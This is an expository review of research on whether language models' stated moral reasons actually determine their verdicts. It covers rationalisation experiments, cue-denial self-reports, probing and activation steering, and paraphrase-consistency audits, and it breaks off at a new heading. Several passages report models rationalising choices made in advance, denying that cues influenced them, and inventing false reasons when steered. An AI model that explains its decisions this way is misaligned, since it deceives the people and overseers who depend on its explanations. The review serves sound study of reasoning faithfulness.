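Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tested whether models' actions fit their stated reasons. They collected over 600 responses to six classic dilemmas from 13 models and sorted the reasons by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to applying abstract principles. The association between reasoning stage and chosen action was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models, including Llama 4 Scout, often paired high-stage reasons with actions the researchers considered typical of lower stages.

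We would expect a strong association between the stated reasons and the actions if the reasons produced the actions, but also if the model was good at rationalising. The mismatches are more informative, though they depend on how actions are assigned to stages. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at the same stage can defend opposite choices, so some of the mismatches may come from the scoring.

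The quality of a model's argument doesn't show whether its stated reasons drive the verdict. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for good moral arguments. The model learned to argue confidently from whichever ethical framework they assigned, and its verdicts changed less when they reordered the prompt. But it accepted the user's framing more often and got worse at identifying the morals of fables. The researchers warn that their method could produce persuasive rationalisations for a verdict fixed in advance.

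### When the verdict comes first

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows that a model can explain a choice it had no particular reason to make. The researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. The models had not yet settled on an option, since every run had the same text and internal state. The researchers then drew an option at random from the model's probabilities and added it to the conversation. After that, the model preferred that option in about 99% of cases, and its explanations supported it.

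The same reasoning applies to verdicts on the ward. Suppose the neutral prompt gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the model must state its verdict before its reason. Two runs of this prompt are identical until the software draws the first word. If one run then produces "Yes, her father is dying" and the other "No, visiting ends at 8 pm", the difference in reasons cannot have caused the difference in verdicts, because the reasons came after the verdicts. Both reasons may still describe considerations that helped set the probability at 0.7, but neither can explain why its run produced "yes" or "no".

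Models did better at explaining a choice when a reason for it was already available. In a control condition, the researchers put both a secret choice and a reason for it into the conversation, and the models later gave that reason. This is some support for asking a model to reason before it decides, since it can then report reasoning that already exists.

Models also tend to defend a verdict once they have given it. In the experiments in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models saw an earlier answer and could reconsider it. They favoured the answer when it appeared as their own, but this bias almost disappeared when the prompt credited the answer to another model. *OMIT the Action* (2026) suggests that something similar happens in moral dilemmas. Two of its prompting methods could make models more inclined to choose inaction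 under each of two opposed framings, even though both methods involved reasoning. The proposed explanation is that the model first leaned toward inaction and then used the reasoning to justify it.

### Changing the reasoning to see if the verdict follows

*MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, includes an experiment much like the swap on the ward. Researchers recorded each model's choice after its own reasoning. They then replaced that reasoning with an expert's, which either supported or opposed the model's choice, and recorded the choice again. They concluded that the content of the reasoning can change the choice.

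This is good evidence that models use the reasoning they are shown, but weaker evidence about what produced their original choices. A model that changes its answer in response to a philosopher's objection may still have rationalised its first answer.

Huang and colleagues changed the ethical framework instead. They started from a correlation between consistent reasoning and correct answers. Answers with the same leading framework at every step matched the labels in existing collections of moral scenarios 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for answers whose leading framework changed at every step. The gap was 6.7 points for GPT-5 and was reversed for Llama 3.3 70B, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The paper presents the correlation as a pilot result, but in its tables the figures come from the main run. Even a reliable correlation would not show that consistency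 helps, because easy scenarios could produce both steady reasoning and correct answers.

The researchers therefore had six OpenAI models judge 100 scenarios under four conditions. The models either reasoned in set steps or answered freely, and either chose their own frameworks or followed an assigned one. The table gives the share of correct verdicts. The right-hand column averages the results for five assigned frameworks.

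| | Model chooses frameworks | Assigned framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Set steps** | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| **Free-form answer** | 53.8% | 54.0% |

When models were assigned a framework, about 96% of their answers mainly used it. Assigning a framework lowered accuracy by 7.4 points when the models reasoned step by step, and made almost no difference otherwise. Huang and colleagues conclude that models reason best when they can combine several frameworks in an organised way.

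The experiment is clear evidence against forcing a framework on a model, but it doesn't show that consistency itself is harmful. One of the five frameworks, which defines morality as a bargain between self-interested parties, fits many everyday scenarios poorly. A model that chose one suitable framework and used it consistently might do better than the average of all five.

The fall in accuracy shows that assigning a framework changed some verdicts. The mode of reasoning may have produced those changes, or the instruction may have changed the verdicts directly and the reasoning followed. Changes that cancel out don't affect accuracy, so many verdicts could have changed even where the scores were nearly equal, as they were for free-form answers. Counting how often the verdict on the same scenario changed between frameworks would be more informative.

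In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues tried to argue Llama and Qwen models out of their verdicts. An appeal to consequences changed the verdict in 80% of answers that had switched frameworks partway through, but in only 40% of those that had kept to one. This fits the idea that a model is less likely to change its verdict in response to an outcome cue when it has reasoned in one mode throughout. However, each group had only 20 answers, and the researchers counted a verdict as changed when the model reported that it had changed.

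### Asking the model what moved it

Such reports are not always reliable. After some cued choices, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it and, if so, whether this had affected its choice. In 78% of trials from conditions where choices had moved significantly against the cue, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had any effect.

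In one example, GPT-5.2 mentioned a remark that people tend to prefer saving the elderly, but wrote that the remark hadn't influenced its choice, which was simply to save three people over two. This justification is based on outcomes, and a reader would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

The denial may even have been true, so the 78% is not a rate of false statements. The researchers identified backfires from the choice rate for a whole condition, which doesn't show which individual choices the cue changed. Suppose a model saves the men in 50 of 100 choices without a cue and in 65 when a cue favours the women. The cue may have changed only 15 choices, and the model could then truthfully deny an effect in the other 85.

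On the test of social stereotypes, GPT-5.2 reported that the cue had an effect in 79% of trials from conditions where choices had moved in the cue's direction, but in only 25% of trials from conditions where they had moved the opposite way. Unless the cues that backfired changed far fewer choices, these reports seem to depend on whether the cue had the expected effect. They may be guesses based on how such a cue would normally work, like those an outsider would make.

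Nearly all of this evidence comes from GPT-5.2, which accounts for 5,100 of the 5,200 trials in which choices moved against the cue. The remaining 100 trials used DeepSeek V3.2, whose replies acknowledged an effect in 92 of them. Both models answered without reasoning first. Another model classified their replies, and the researchers did not formally measure its accuracy.

These cues recommended an answer, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether models correctly report applying a rule or weighing outcomes. But if a model's report of whether a single sentence influenced its answer is unreliable, its report that it applied the rule or weighed the outcomes also needs independent evidence. So do the framework labels in Madur's study, which the models chose for themselves.

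Self-reports can still be partly accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained two models to make choices using randomly generated weights for each option's attributes. The models never saw the weights, but when asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, their answers had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually drove their choices. Untrained models did no better than chance. However, a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, and training may have taught the models facts about their preferences without enabling them to observe how they make decisions.

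A similar experiment could train a model to weigh rules and outcomes in a known proportion and ask it which mattered more. Researchers could then check its answer against that proportion.

### How researchers sort the reasons

Any claim that a model is citing rules or weighing outcomes depends on someone deciding which of its reasons are rule-based and which are outcome-based. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) explain in unusual detail how to do this with court decisions. In their example, a lawyer misses a 15-day appeal deadline because of a hospital stay. A formalistic judge dismisses the appeal because the statute contains no exception, while a less formalistic judge accepts it because of the rule's purpose and the unfairness of dismissing it.

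The researchers developed their guidelines on more than 200 trial decisions and then applied them to 272 decisions by two Czech supreme courts. At least two trained annotators labeled each paragraph with whichever of eight kinds of argument it contained, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The researchers counted four kinds as formalistic, including arguments from a statute's wording and from case law, and four as non-formalistic, including arguments from a law's purpose and from practical consequences. They ignored arguments that a court mentioned only to reject.

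On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between annotators was about 0.95 for case law but only 0.2 for practical consequences. For arguments from wording, it was 0.54 in one part of the project and 0.28 in the other. Better definitions, more examples and flowcharts helped only a little, and most disagreements were reasonable. In a study of switching, it would therefore be easy to count citations of precedent but hard to count appeals to outcomes, at least in legal texts.

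Annotators also labeled each decision as formalistic or not overall, and they agreed fairly well on this label (0.65). The label was necessary because counting arguments can mislead. A court may quote the statute a dozen times and then decide the case on a single principle.

Most studies of language models use another model to label the reasoning. Samway and colleagues checked Gemini's labels against human ones and got an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. But they checked only reasoning that came before the choice, so we don't know how accurate the labels were for explanations that came after it. In the example with the homeless people, Gemini labeled the reasoning as helping the underprivileged even though it leaned toward the group of higher standing.

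Huang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.859 between the way people and the scoring model divided 100 points among the five frameworks. Cosine similarity is 1 when the proportions are identical, but it can be high even when coders disagree about which framework should receive the most points. If one coder assigns 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 points and another assigns 20, 35, 15, 25 and 5, the similarity is 0.91. The study's figures for how often models change frameworks depend on which framework received the most points, so the similarity score supports those figures less than it seems to.

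The scoring model also rated those changes as less logical than people did. People found the change of framework logical in 94.4% of 90 judgments, while the model's average rating was about 0.19 out of 1. Nearly all of that average came from answers without any change, which automatically received a 1.

Blandfort and colleagues distinguish the reasons a model mentions from the one that seems to decide its verdict. In DeepSeek's reasoning about everyday dilemmas, duty came up about half the time but was the main reason in only about 14% of cases without a cue. The most common main reasons were preventing harm (34%) and honesty (32%). Neither belongs clearly to rules or to outcomes. Someone can treat honesty, for example, as a duty or value it for its effects.

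The neutral answer in the opening ward example raises the same difficulties: "The rule protects patients' rest, but her father may not live until morning." Coders will find both a rule and an outcome if they record everything the answer mentions, but only outcomes if they look for the deciding reason, because the answer's only reason for the rule is that it benefits patients.

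## Evidence from inside the models

Someone classifying a model's answer often has to guess which of the stated reasons affected the verdict. Researchers who can inspect the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt can check whether those numbers differ between rule questions and outcome questions before the model writes anything. They can then change the numbers to see whether the verdict changes.

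### Probes, directions and steering

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates that list in a series of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and uses 3,584 numbers per token. Researchers often look at the activations for the last token of the prompt, because the model uses them to choose the first word of its answer.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, and four prompts about hospital visits produced these activations:

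| | Correct answer is no | Correct answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule question** | (1, 1) | (1, 5) |
| **Outcome question** | (5, 1) | (5, 5) |

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a label from the activations. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Researchers fit the weights on labeled examples and then test the probe on new ones. In this example, the first number indicates the type of question. A probe with weights (1, 0) and a constant of −3 gives a total of −2 for rule questions and 2 for outcome questions, which convert to probabilities of 12% and 88% that the question is about outcomes.

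The weights also define a direction in activation space, the space of all possible lists of activations. Moving along (1, 0) changes the type of question but not the answer, while moving along (0, 1) changes only the answer. In a real model, a direction usually combines thousands of numbers.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. Activation steering tests this by changing the activations while the model runs:

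*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *v* is a direction of length 1, and *α* is the distance *h* is moved along *v*. The rule question has activations (1, 5). Adding 4 × (1, 0) gives (5, 5), the activations of the matching outcome question, and the later layers use these new values. If the verdict changes, the model's answer can depend on that direction.

### A direction for the question and a direction for the answer

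Shi used these methods to test whether models distinguish rule questions from outcome questions or represent only a general strictness associated with both rules and prohibitions. For each type of question, the dataset includes items whose correct answer is "acceptable" and items whose correct answer is "unacceptable", with 180 training items for each of the four combinations. If a model represented only strictness, a probe would tend to confuse rule questions whose answer is "acceptable" with outcome questions whose answer is "unacceptable".

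Shi trained one probe for the type of question and another for the answer, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table shows the correlation between each probe's direction and the labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

| Model | Question direction and question type | Question direction and answer | Answer direction and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
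| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 |

The answer direction was also almost unrelated to the type of question. Qwen's activations therefore contain two separate pieces of information, as do the other two models' activations.

The near-zero correlations are less surprising given that the dataset balances the two labels. A direction that closely tracks one label can therefore correlate only weakly with the other. For example, the correlation between Mistral's question direction and the answer could not have exceeded about 0.21.

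The answer direction also tracks the answer that the source dataset marks as correct. On 240 test items, the answer probe identified the correct label every time, while Qwen gave the correct answer on 61.3%. So the results separate the type of question from the expected answer, but they don't show that the answer direction is the model's own verdict.

### Pushing along the question direction

Shi then scaled the question direction to about 14% of the length of Qwen's activation vector at the last token of the prompt and added it to that vector. Shi measured the log odds that the model would say "acceptable" or "yes" rather than "unacceptable" or "no".

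On rule questions, the push raised this measure by 2.0 when the correct answer was "acceptable" and by 2.9 when it was "unacceptable". A rise of 2 multiplies the odds of "acceptable" by about 7.4, enough to raise a 10% chance to 45%. Pushing the opposite way on outcome questions lowered the measure by 0.6 and 1.4. Rewriting outcome questions as rule questions moved it by a similar amount, so in this model, pushing on the activations can have as large an effect as changing the wording.

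Disturbing the model in any direction may produce some of the effect. At a lower strength, the question direction moved the measure by 1.7 on average, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random directions. Two is a small number of controls, but the difference is fairly large.

More seriously, the paper contradicts itself about which way the push works. Its main results show a rise of 2.0 for rule questions whose correct answer is "acceptable", but a separate test of ten neighbouring layers shows a fall of 1.1 for the same question type, model, layer and strength. The paper also states that the push moves the model toward outcome questions, yet explains the rise in "acceptable" answers by a learned link between rules and permission. The direction probably influences verdicts, but these figures don't show how.

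### Ten pairs with opposite answers

The handwritten pairs provide a more precise test. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare medicine and two patients who need it, a 10-year-old child and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Both questions are about whether it is acceptable to treat the older patient. The rule question includes the statement that the first-come, first-served rule must be followed, and the expected answer is yes. The outcome question instead includes the statement that treating the child would save about 60 more years of life, and the expected answer is no.

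Without steering, Qwen answered 4 of the 10 rule questions and 8 of the 10 outcome questions correctly. Steering raised the rule score to 7 and changed no outcome verdicts, although it moved the odds on the outcome questions about as much as on the rule questions. Shi argues that a general push toward "acceptable" would have changed verdicts on both types of question, and concludes that the effect of steering must depend on the type of question.

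Three changed verdicts are too few to support that conclusion. The reported interval for the new rule score runs from 35% to 91%, which includes the original 40%. Shi suggests that the model was already confident about the outcome questions, so even a large push could not change its verdicts on them. In that case, a general push toward "acceptable" could produce the same pattern. In the medicine example, it would correct a wrong "no" to the rule question but leave a confident "no" to the outcome question unchanged.

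If the push was toward outcome questions, it is also odd that it improved answers to rule questions. A model that treated the waiting-list question more like a question about years of life should become less willing to treat the older patient.

### How much of this is just wording?

The probe could be detecting phrases such as "given the social rule" instead of anything about moral reasoning. On test items that used the same templates as the training items, classifiers that only counted words and short phrases matched the probe's 100% accuracy. Shi therefore wrote 32 items with new phrasings. On these, the word-counting classifiers fell to 50% and 44%, and the probe to 59.4%. A hand-made list of keywords scored 75.0%.

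The probe got 19 items right and the keyword list got 24, while guessing would get about 16. The probe's lead over guessing could easily be chance. Keywords were always likely to do fairly well, because a question has to indicate whether it is about a rule or an outcome. Still, the result gives little reason to think the probe detects anything deeper than those keywords. Shi also left out each of the four source collections in turn, training the probe on the others and testing it on the one left out. It scored at least 90% on three of them. On the fourth, where rule and outcome questions open with the same words, it scored 52%.

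The direction also failed to predict the model's reasoning style on neutral prompts, which point to neither rules nor outcomes (correlation −0.056). This is the most relevant test for the neutral ward prompt, but the reported p-value implies a sample of only about 25 prompts, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

Removing the two directions from Qwen's activations had almost no selective effect on its judgments. The model may store the same information in several places, as Shi suggests, or it may rarely depend on these directions. So adding a direction can change a verdict even if the model reaches its usual verdict without it.

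The remaining evidence indicates that these models represent how a question is framed separately from the answer it calls for, and that altering the representation of the framing can change the model's verdict. A model used on a hospital ward could therefore represent that a nurse has asked about the rule without representing that the answer should be no. This evidence does not establish whether the model then reasons from the rule.

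### Setting the balance between two theories

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) tried to control the balance directly in *Where Paths Split*. Their method lets a user ask for, say, 70% utilitarianism and 30% deontology.

Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward units, which process it at each token. The researchers looked for layers where utilitarian and deontological reasoning shared some attention heads but used mostly different feed-forward units. There, they blocked the signal from the shared heads to the units for the unwanted theory. They then extracted one direction for each theory and made the smallest change to the activations that gave the two directions the requested balance. For a 70:30 split favoring utilitarianism, the utilitarian score must exceed the deontological score by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, before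 scaling.

On 495 everyday conflicts from Reddit, Llama 2 7B's average result was within 5 percentage points of the target at all eleven settings, while Vicuna 7B's was up to 14 points off. Writing the desired weights in the prompt gave much less gradual control. Llama 2 produced 76% utilitarianism when the prompt specified 60%, and 10% when it specified 40%.

However, these percentages measure which theory the model is about to name. Each answer includes the words "From a", and the researchers compared the probabilities that the next word would begin "utilitarian" or "deontological". They also chose the feed-forward units by how closely each one matched the model's internal vector for the theory's name. A method built around the theory's name could well make that name more likely without changing much else. For example, an answer could begin "From a utilitarian perspective" and still justify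 its verdict with a rule, such as the visiting hours. Yuan and colleagues also report a human evaluation that supports their method, but their main figures don't measure the model's reasons or verdicts.

### Two vectors with nearly the same effect

In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built a vector from the difference between a neutral instruction and an instruction to reason as a Kantian, who judges an act by the rule it follows. They built a second vector in the same way for utilitarianism. Another model then scored the reasoning in every answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each theory.

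Instructions in the prompt worked much better than the vectors. On eight new situations, switching from one theory's instruction to the other's changed a theory's score by an average of 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the model and the instruction. Switching between the two vectors changed it by no more than about 0.05. At the larger of two strengths, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 5% to 31% of comparisons.

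For example, suppose the Kantian vector is (4, 1) and the utilitarian vector is (4, −1). Their average, (4, 0), is the part they share. The remainders, (0, 1) and (0, −1), distinguish them and account for 1/17, or about 6%, of each vector's squared length. In the real models, the figure was 5% to 8%. The shared part closely resembled the effect of asking the model to apply some ethical theory without saying which, so the Kantian vector mostly represented a general request for ethical theory.

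This criticism applies only partly to Shi, who compared rule questions directly with outcome questions, so much of what they share cancels out. But Xu and Sun also tested vectors that run from one theory to the other. At their natural size, these vectors had about a tenth of the effect of a prompt, no more than a random vector had. Making them larger raised this to 25% to 40% of a prompt's effect before answer quality fell too far.

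The two sets of results can both be right, because Xu and Sun measured reasons and Shi measured verdicts. Pushing the activations might change whether the daughter gets in while hardly changing the kind of reason the model gives. But the scores for reasons have their own weakness, because when a second model rescored the answers, its Kantian scores correlated only 0.22 to 0.34 with the originals.

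### Turning sensitivity to context up and down

The vector in Sauter and Schirmer's steering experiment came from pairs of dilemmas with and without an added clause, such as one that spells out the benefit of breaking a rule. For each pair, they subtracted the activations for the original case from those for the longer version. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to pairs where the clause had made the model more willing to break the rule:

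*s* = Σ *w*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ with clause − *h*ᵢ without) / Σ *w*ᵢ

The weight *w*ᵢ is how much the clause raised the probability of breaking the rule, or zero if it didn't raise it. A pair with an increase of 0.3 therefore counts three times as much as a pair with an increase of 0.1.

They tested this on 32 new dilemmas, using only Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the vector made the model respond more strongly to outcome clauses, emotional details and personal closeness. Subtracting the vector weakened these responses and eventually reversed them. At full strength, adding the vector had a larger effect than a system prompt that told the model to emphasise the clause. Subtracting it also had a larger effect than an instruction to play the clause down, except for outcome clauses, where the instruction worked better. Using the vector lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics by 1 to 3 percentage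 points.

Sauter and Schirmer describe this as control over sensitivity to context, but the vector could simply make rule-breaking more likely. As in their main experiment, every added clause favoured breaking the rule, and the weights removed any pair where the clause had the opposite effect. The reversal fits this reading, since a model that merely ignored the clause would only return to its original verdict.

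Adding clauses that favour keeping the rule could separate the two explanations. In the ward example, such a clause might say that the patient in the next bed has not slept for two days. With that clause in the prompt, a vector that increases sensitivity should make the model less willing to admit the daughter, while a vector that favours breaking rules should make it more willing.

### An audit of Llama's neurons

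Steering tests a direction that researchers have already chosen. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead looked at which parts of the model were active on 54 moral prompts. They used Transluce, a platform that generates a short description of what each neuron (a single unit inside the model) responds to.

About 5% of the neurons the platform listed had descriptions related to ethics. When the researchers ranked the neurons by activity, the highest of these typically came third for trolley problems and ninth for other prompts. Many of the most active neurons had descriptions that matched parts of the setting, such as levers or lasers. Changing how the trolley was diverted reordered the top eight neurons somewhat more than changing who was on the tracks.

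Dasdan and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary of a case selects a frame, such as railways or medicine, and that the model then works out its answer within it. "Frame" here means the subject area, not whether a question is about rules or outcomes. All three ward prompts describe a hospital, so the hypothesis alone doesn't predict different verdicts for them.

They list four other explanations. A neuron for levers may be active only because the prompt contains the word "lever". Knowledge of the setting may properly inform the judgment, as medical knowledge would on the ward. The model may have kept recommending intervention, however the trolley was diverted, because it was counting five lives against one. And training may have made the model cautious about comparing groups of people, which would explain its hesitant answers when the victims' identities varied.

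The audit's results don't show which of these explanations is correct. The researchers changed nothing inside the model and kept only one response per prompt. Their activity scores also combine neuron activity from reading the dilemma and writing the answer, so an active ethics neuron could reflect moral language in the model's own reply. The researchers propose testing paraphrases with the same moral content, then altering the candidate neurons to see whether the verdict changes.

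### Larger models

The models Shi steered are far smaller than the leading commercial models. Two studies of open models with up to 72 billion parameters report mixed results on what changes with size.

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five collections of ethical judgments, including one for deontology and one for utilitarianism. When those two probes confidently disagreed about a case, the model's answers varied more between runs. The correlation was between 0.29 and 0.36 in three models, including Llama 3.3 70B. Competing considerations inside the model might make its verdict unstable, which could help explain borderline cases. But the researchers did not control for difficulty, and hard cases might cause both the disagreement and the variation.

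Their later checks also weakened the case for the probes. Paraphrasing a scenario often changed what the probes predicted. Steering along the probe directions changed whether the model preferred option A or option B, but didn't make its ethical judgments more accurate. The probes had apparently learned something about the format of the test.

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (2026) covers 13 models and six moral systems. Each system had its own direction, but pushing a model along one direction could work in place of pushing it along another. The proposed explanation is that they all act through a small shared set of directions that express endorsement. Xu and Sun found something similar in smaller models, so larger models, at least up to 72 billion parameters, do not seem to have separate controls for each moral system. Neither study tested matched rule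 and outcome questions, so Shi's result still needs to be repeated in larger models.

### When the model reasons first

Shi measured only the first word of the answer, which leaves out the written reasoning that many current models produce before they decide. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, steered a model while it reasoned. They used 175 statements about values to find a direction in Qwen2.5-14B that separated support from opposition. Steering the model along this direction also changed its judgments about whether headlines were positive and whether factual claims were true.

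The researchers then asked the model to reason before answering and pushed it toward a wrong answer. It often produced false reasons to support that answer. For example, when pushed toward "yes" on whether "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and answered yes. On a question about frogs and toads, it emphasised their differences when pushed toward "no" and their shared classification when pushed toward "yes".

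So reasoning written before the verdict can still be rationalisation, and a rule prompt could work the same way. But Lu and colleagues imposed the push themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary wording has this effect.

Researchers could test whether the wording affects the verdict before the model starts reasoning by measuring the model's activations along both directions as it reads the rule prompt and the outcome prompt. If the activations already differ along the direction for support and opposition before any reasoning appears, the wording has probably influenced the verdict by then. If they differ at that point only along the direction for the type of question, and the model moves toward yes or no as it reasons, the reasoning is more likely to have made the difference.

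## How to test a model for switching, with a worked audit

A fair test checks both that the verdict stays the same when nothing relevant changes and that it changes when something relevant does.

### Four measurements of a coherent policy

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, by Arno Libert, Derck Prinzhorn and Daan Henselmans, turns this two-sided standard into four measurements. The researchers gave nine models three simulated jobs, each ending in a single decision. A monitoring agent at an industrial plant detects a leak and must either intervene or follow its instructions to wait for legal review. A technical-support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because they couldn't afford it. A financial company's agent can answer a customer's question about data policies or just send a link, as the company prefers.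 The researchers consider both options defensible in each job, so they score how consistently a model chooses rather than which option it chooses.

Each scenario had five paraphrases at each of five levels of stakes. In the leak scenario, for example, the stakes range from a contained breach to one that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. Each of the 25 combinations ran 100 times. Further versions added a fact that settles the dilemma, such as a manager's permission to intervene.

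| Measurement | What it requires | A test on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Paraphrases produce the same rate of "yes" | Reword the story without changing its facts |
| Monotonicity | As stakes rise, the rate moves in one direction or stays put | Add more sleeping patients to the father's room |
| Decisiveness | The rate is close to 0 or 1 | Run the same case many times |
| Avoiding dominated options | The model takes the option that everyone involved prefers and the authorities permit | The doctor, the family and the other patients all want the visit |

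No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios. Paraphrasing alone changed the rate by up to 99 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97 for GPT-5.4. These are each model's worst results across fifteen combinations of scenario and stakes, so they don't describe its typical behaviour. But chance can't explain gaps that large between rates based on 100 runs each. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one combination.

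Good behaviour in one scenario didn't carry over to the others. On an overall score where 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.99 for the leak and 0.21 for the data policies. Rising stakes caused fewer problems, with only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scoring below 0.9 on monotonicity.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows why the standard requires both steady verdicts and a change of verdict when there is a reason for one. The model answered the data-policy question directly in nearly every run, whatever the stakes. It sometimes did so even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

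The researchers warn that a firm preference is the easiest way to score well on the first three measurements, so training a model on the score might produce rigid rule-following. A model that always turned away late visitors would get full marks for stability, monotonicity and decisiveness. Only the versions with a settled answer would reveal the problem, because the model would get half of them wrong.

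### Subtracting chance from the spread between paraphrases

Suppose a model runs 100 times on each of five paraphrases of the ward case and admits the daughter at rates of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. The average is 0.50, and the variance between the paraphrases is

*s*² = (0.30² + 0.15² + 0² + 0.15² + 0.30²) / 4 = 0.05625

Some spread would appear even if the wording had no effect. Count each admission as 1 and each refusal as 0. If the chance of admission is *p*, a single run has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent runs has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Five paraphrases with the same true rate would therefore show, on average, a variance of

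0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025

Subtracting this leaves a variance of 0.05375 from the wording itself. Its square root is about 0.23, so a typical paraphrase is about 23 points from the average. With only 10 runs per paraphrase, the chance term would be 0.025, nearly half of the observed variance.

To get a score between 0 and 1, the researchers compare the result with 0.30, the largest variance that five rates can have. This occurs when two paraphrases always get one verdict and three always get the other. If this were the only level of stakes, the stability score would be 1 − √(0.05375/0.30), or about 0.58. A model with rates of 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55 has a variance of only 0.00145, which is less than chance alone would produce, so the formula sets the wording's share to zero and the model scores 1.

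The correction is slightly too large when paraphrases really differ, because rates far from 0.5 vary less by chance. Calculating the chance variance for each of the five rates and then averaging gives 0.00205 instead of 0.0025, a difference too small to matter here.

### Is a steady rate near one half a fault?

The decisiveness score is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the levels of stakes. A rate *p* of 0.5 gives 0, 0.7 gives 0.16 and 0.9 gives 0.64.

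Because *p* here is averaged over all five paraphrases, a low score doesn't by itself show that a model gives different verdicts on the same prompt. If a model always admits the daughter under two paraphrases and never under the other three, *p* is 0.4 and the score is 0.04, yet rerunning any one of those prompts would give the same verdict every time. On the data-policy job, six of the nine models scored below 0.20, and the researchers infer that the same prompt produces opposite verdicts about half the time. Those scores could also come from models that answer each paraphrase consistently but give opposite answers to different paraphrases.

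If the rate really is 0.5 under every paraphrase, the case may simply be close, though the researchers count this as a fault because the model treats identical cases in opposite ways. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) argues that indecision about hard allocation choices can signal an unresolved moral conflict or a need for more thought. The models in that study almost never expressed indecision, even when the task allowed it, while people did so far more often. Because each answer sounds settled on its own, an even split over many runs may be the only sign that a case is close.

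Whether the split is a fault depends largely on the model's job. *MoReBench* sometimes lets a model that advises a person finish by explaining the trade-offs, but it more often requires a definite answer from a model that acts for itself. An adviser on the ward could tell the nurse that the decision is close. A model that controls the door could refer every such case to the nurse, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* scores as decisive. Either would be better than admitting one daughter and refusing the next for no reason. A lottery can be a fair way to break a tie, but only if the people affected know it is a lottery.

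A rate of 0.5 under all three prompts (neutral, rule and outcome) is not evidence of switching. An audit should report such cases separately, much as Sauter and Schirmer report the share of cases near 0.5 alongside their contextual preference shift.

### The words "yes" and "no"

Changing a prompt's cue can change other things that might affect the verdict. It is easy to overlook a change in which verdict "yes" stands for. Suppose a rule prompt asks "Does the rule forbid this visit?" and an outcome prompt asks "Would it be better to let her in?" A model that tends to say "yes" will keep the daughter out under the rule prompt and admit her under the outcome prompt, without weighing anything differently.

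Huang measured such tendencies in 1.35 million trials with 20 dilemmas and ten models. The basic method is to reverse the question. Suppose a model chooses to admit the daughter in 80% of runs when the question is "Should the nurse let her in?" and in 40% when it is "Should the nurse turn her away?" The average, 60%, estimates the model's support for admitting her, and the 40-point gap measures its bias toward answering "yes".

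That pull could come from the word or from its position, since "yes" usually appears before "no". To separate them, the experimenter also prints the options as "no or yes". If the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20, the word accounts for half the sum of the two gaps, or 30 points, and the position accounts for half their difference, or 10 points.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a gap of 91 points in the other direction. About 70 points came from a pull toward the word "no" and 21 from a pull toward the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a gap of 8 points and would have passed an ordinary test. But when Huang replaced the answer words with neutral labels such as A and B and varied their meaning and order, Luna showed a 42-point pull toward the affirmative verdict, the one that endorses whatever the question proposes. Reversing the question had not revealed this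 pull, perhaps because an opposite pull toward the word "no" cancelled it.

These pulls are strongest on cases where a model is nearly undecided, so a susceptible model can look robust when tested on easy cases. They can also distort a comparison between prompts that end with the same question, if the cue in one prompt brings the model closer to undecided.

Huang's remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have another model record it. In this format, the models committed to a decision in 97.5% of answers, and recorders from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. This works best when there are only two possible decisions. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked two people to sort free-text answers into five verdicts, the two people agreed 66% of the time, but they agreed 89% of the time on whether the narrator was to blame at all.

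### The option that requires doing nothing

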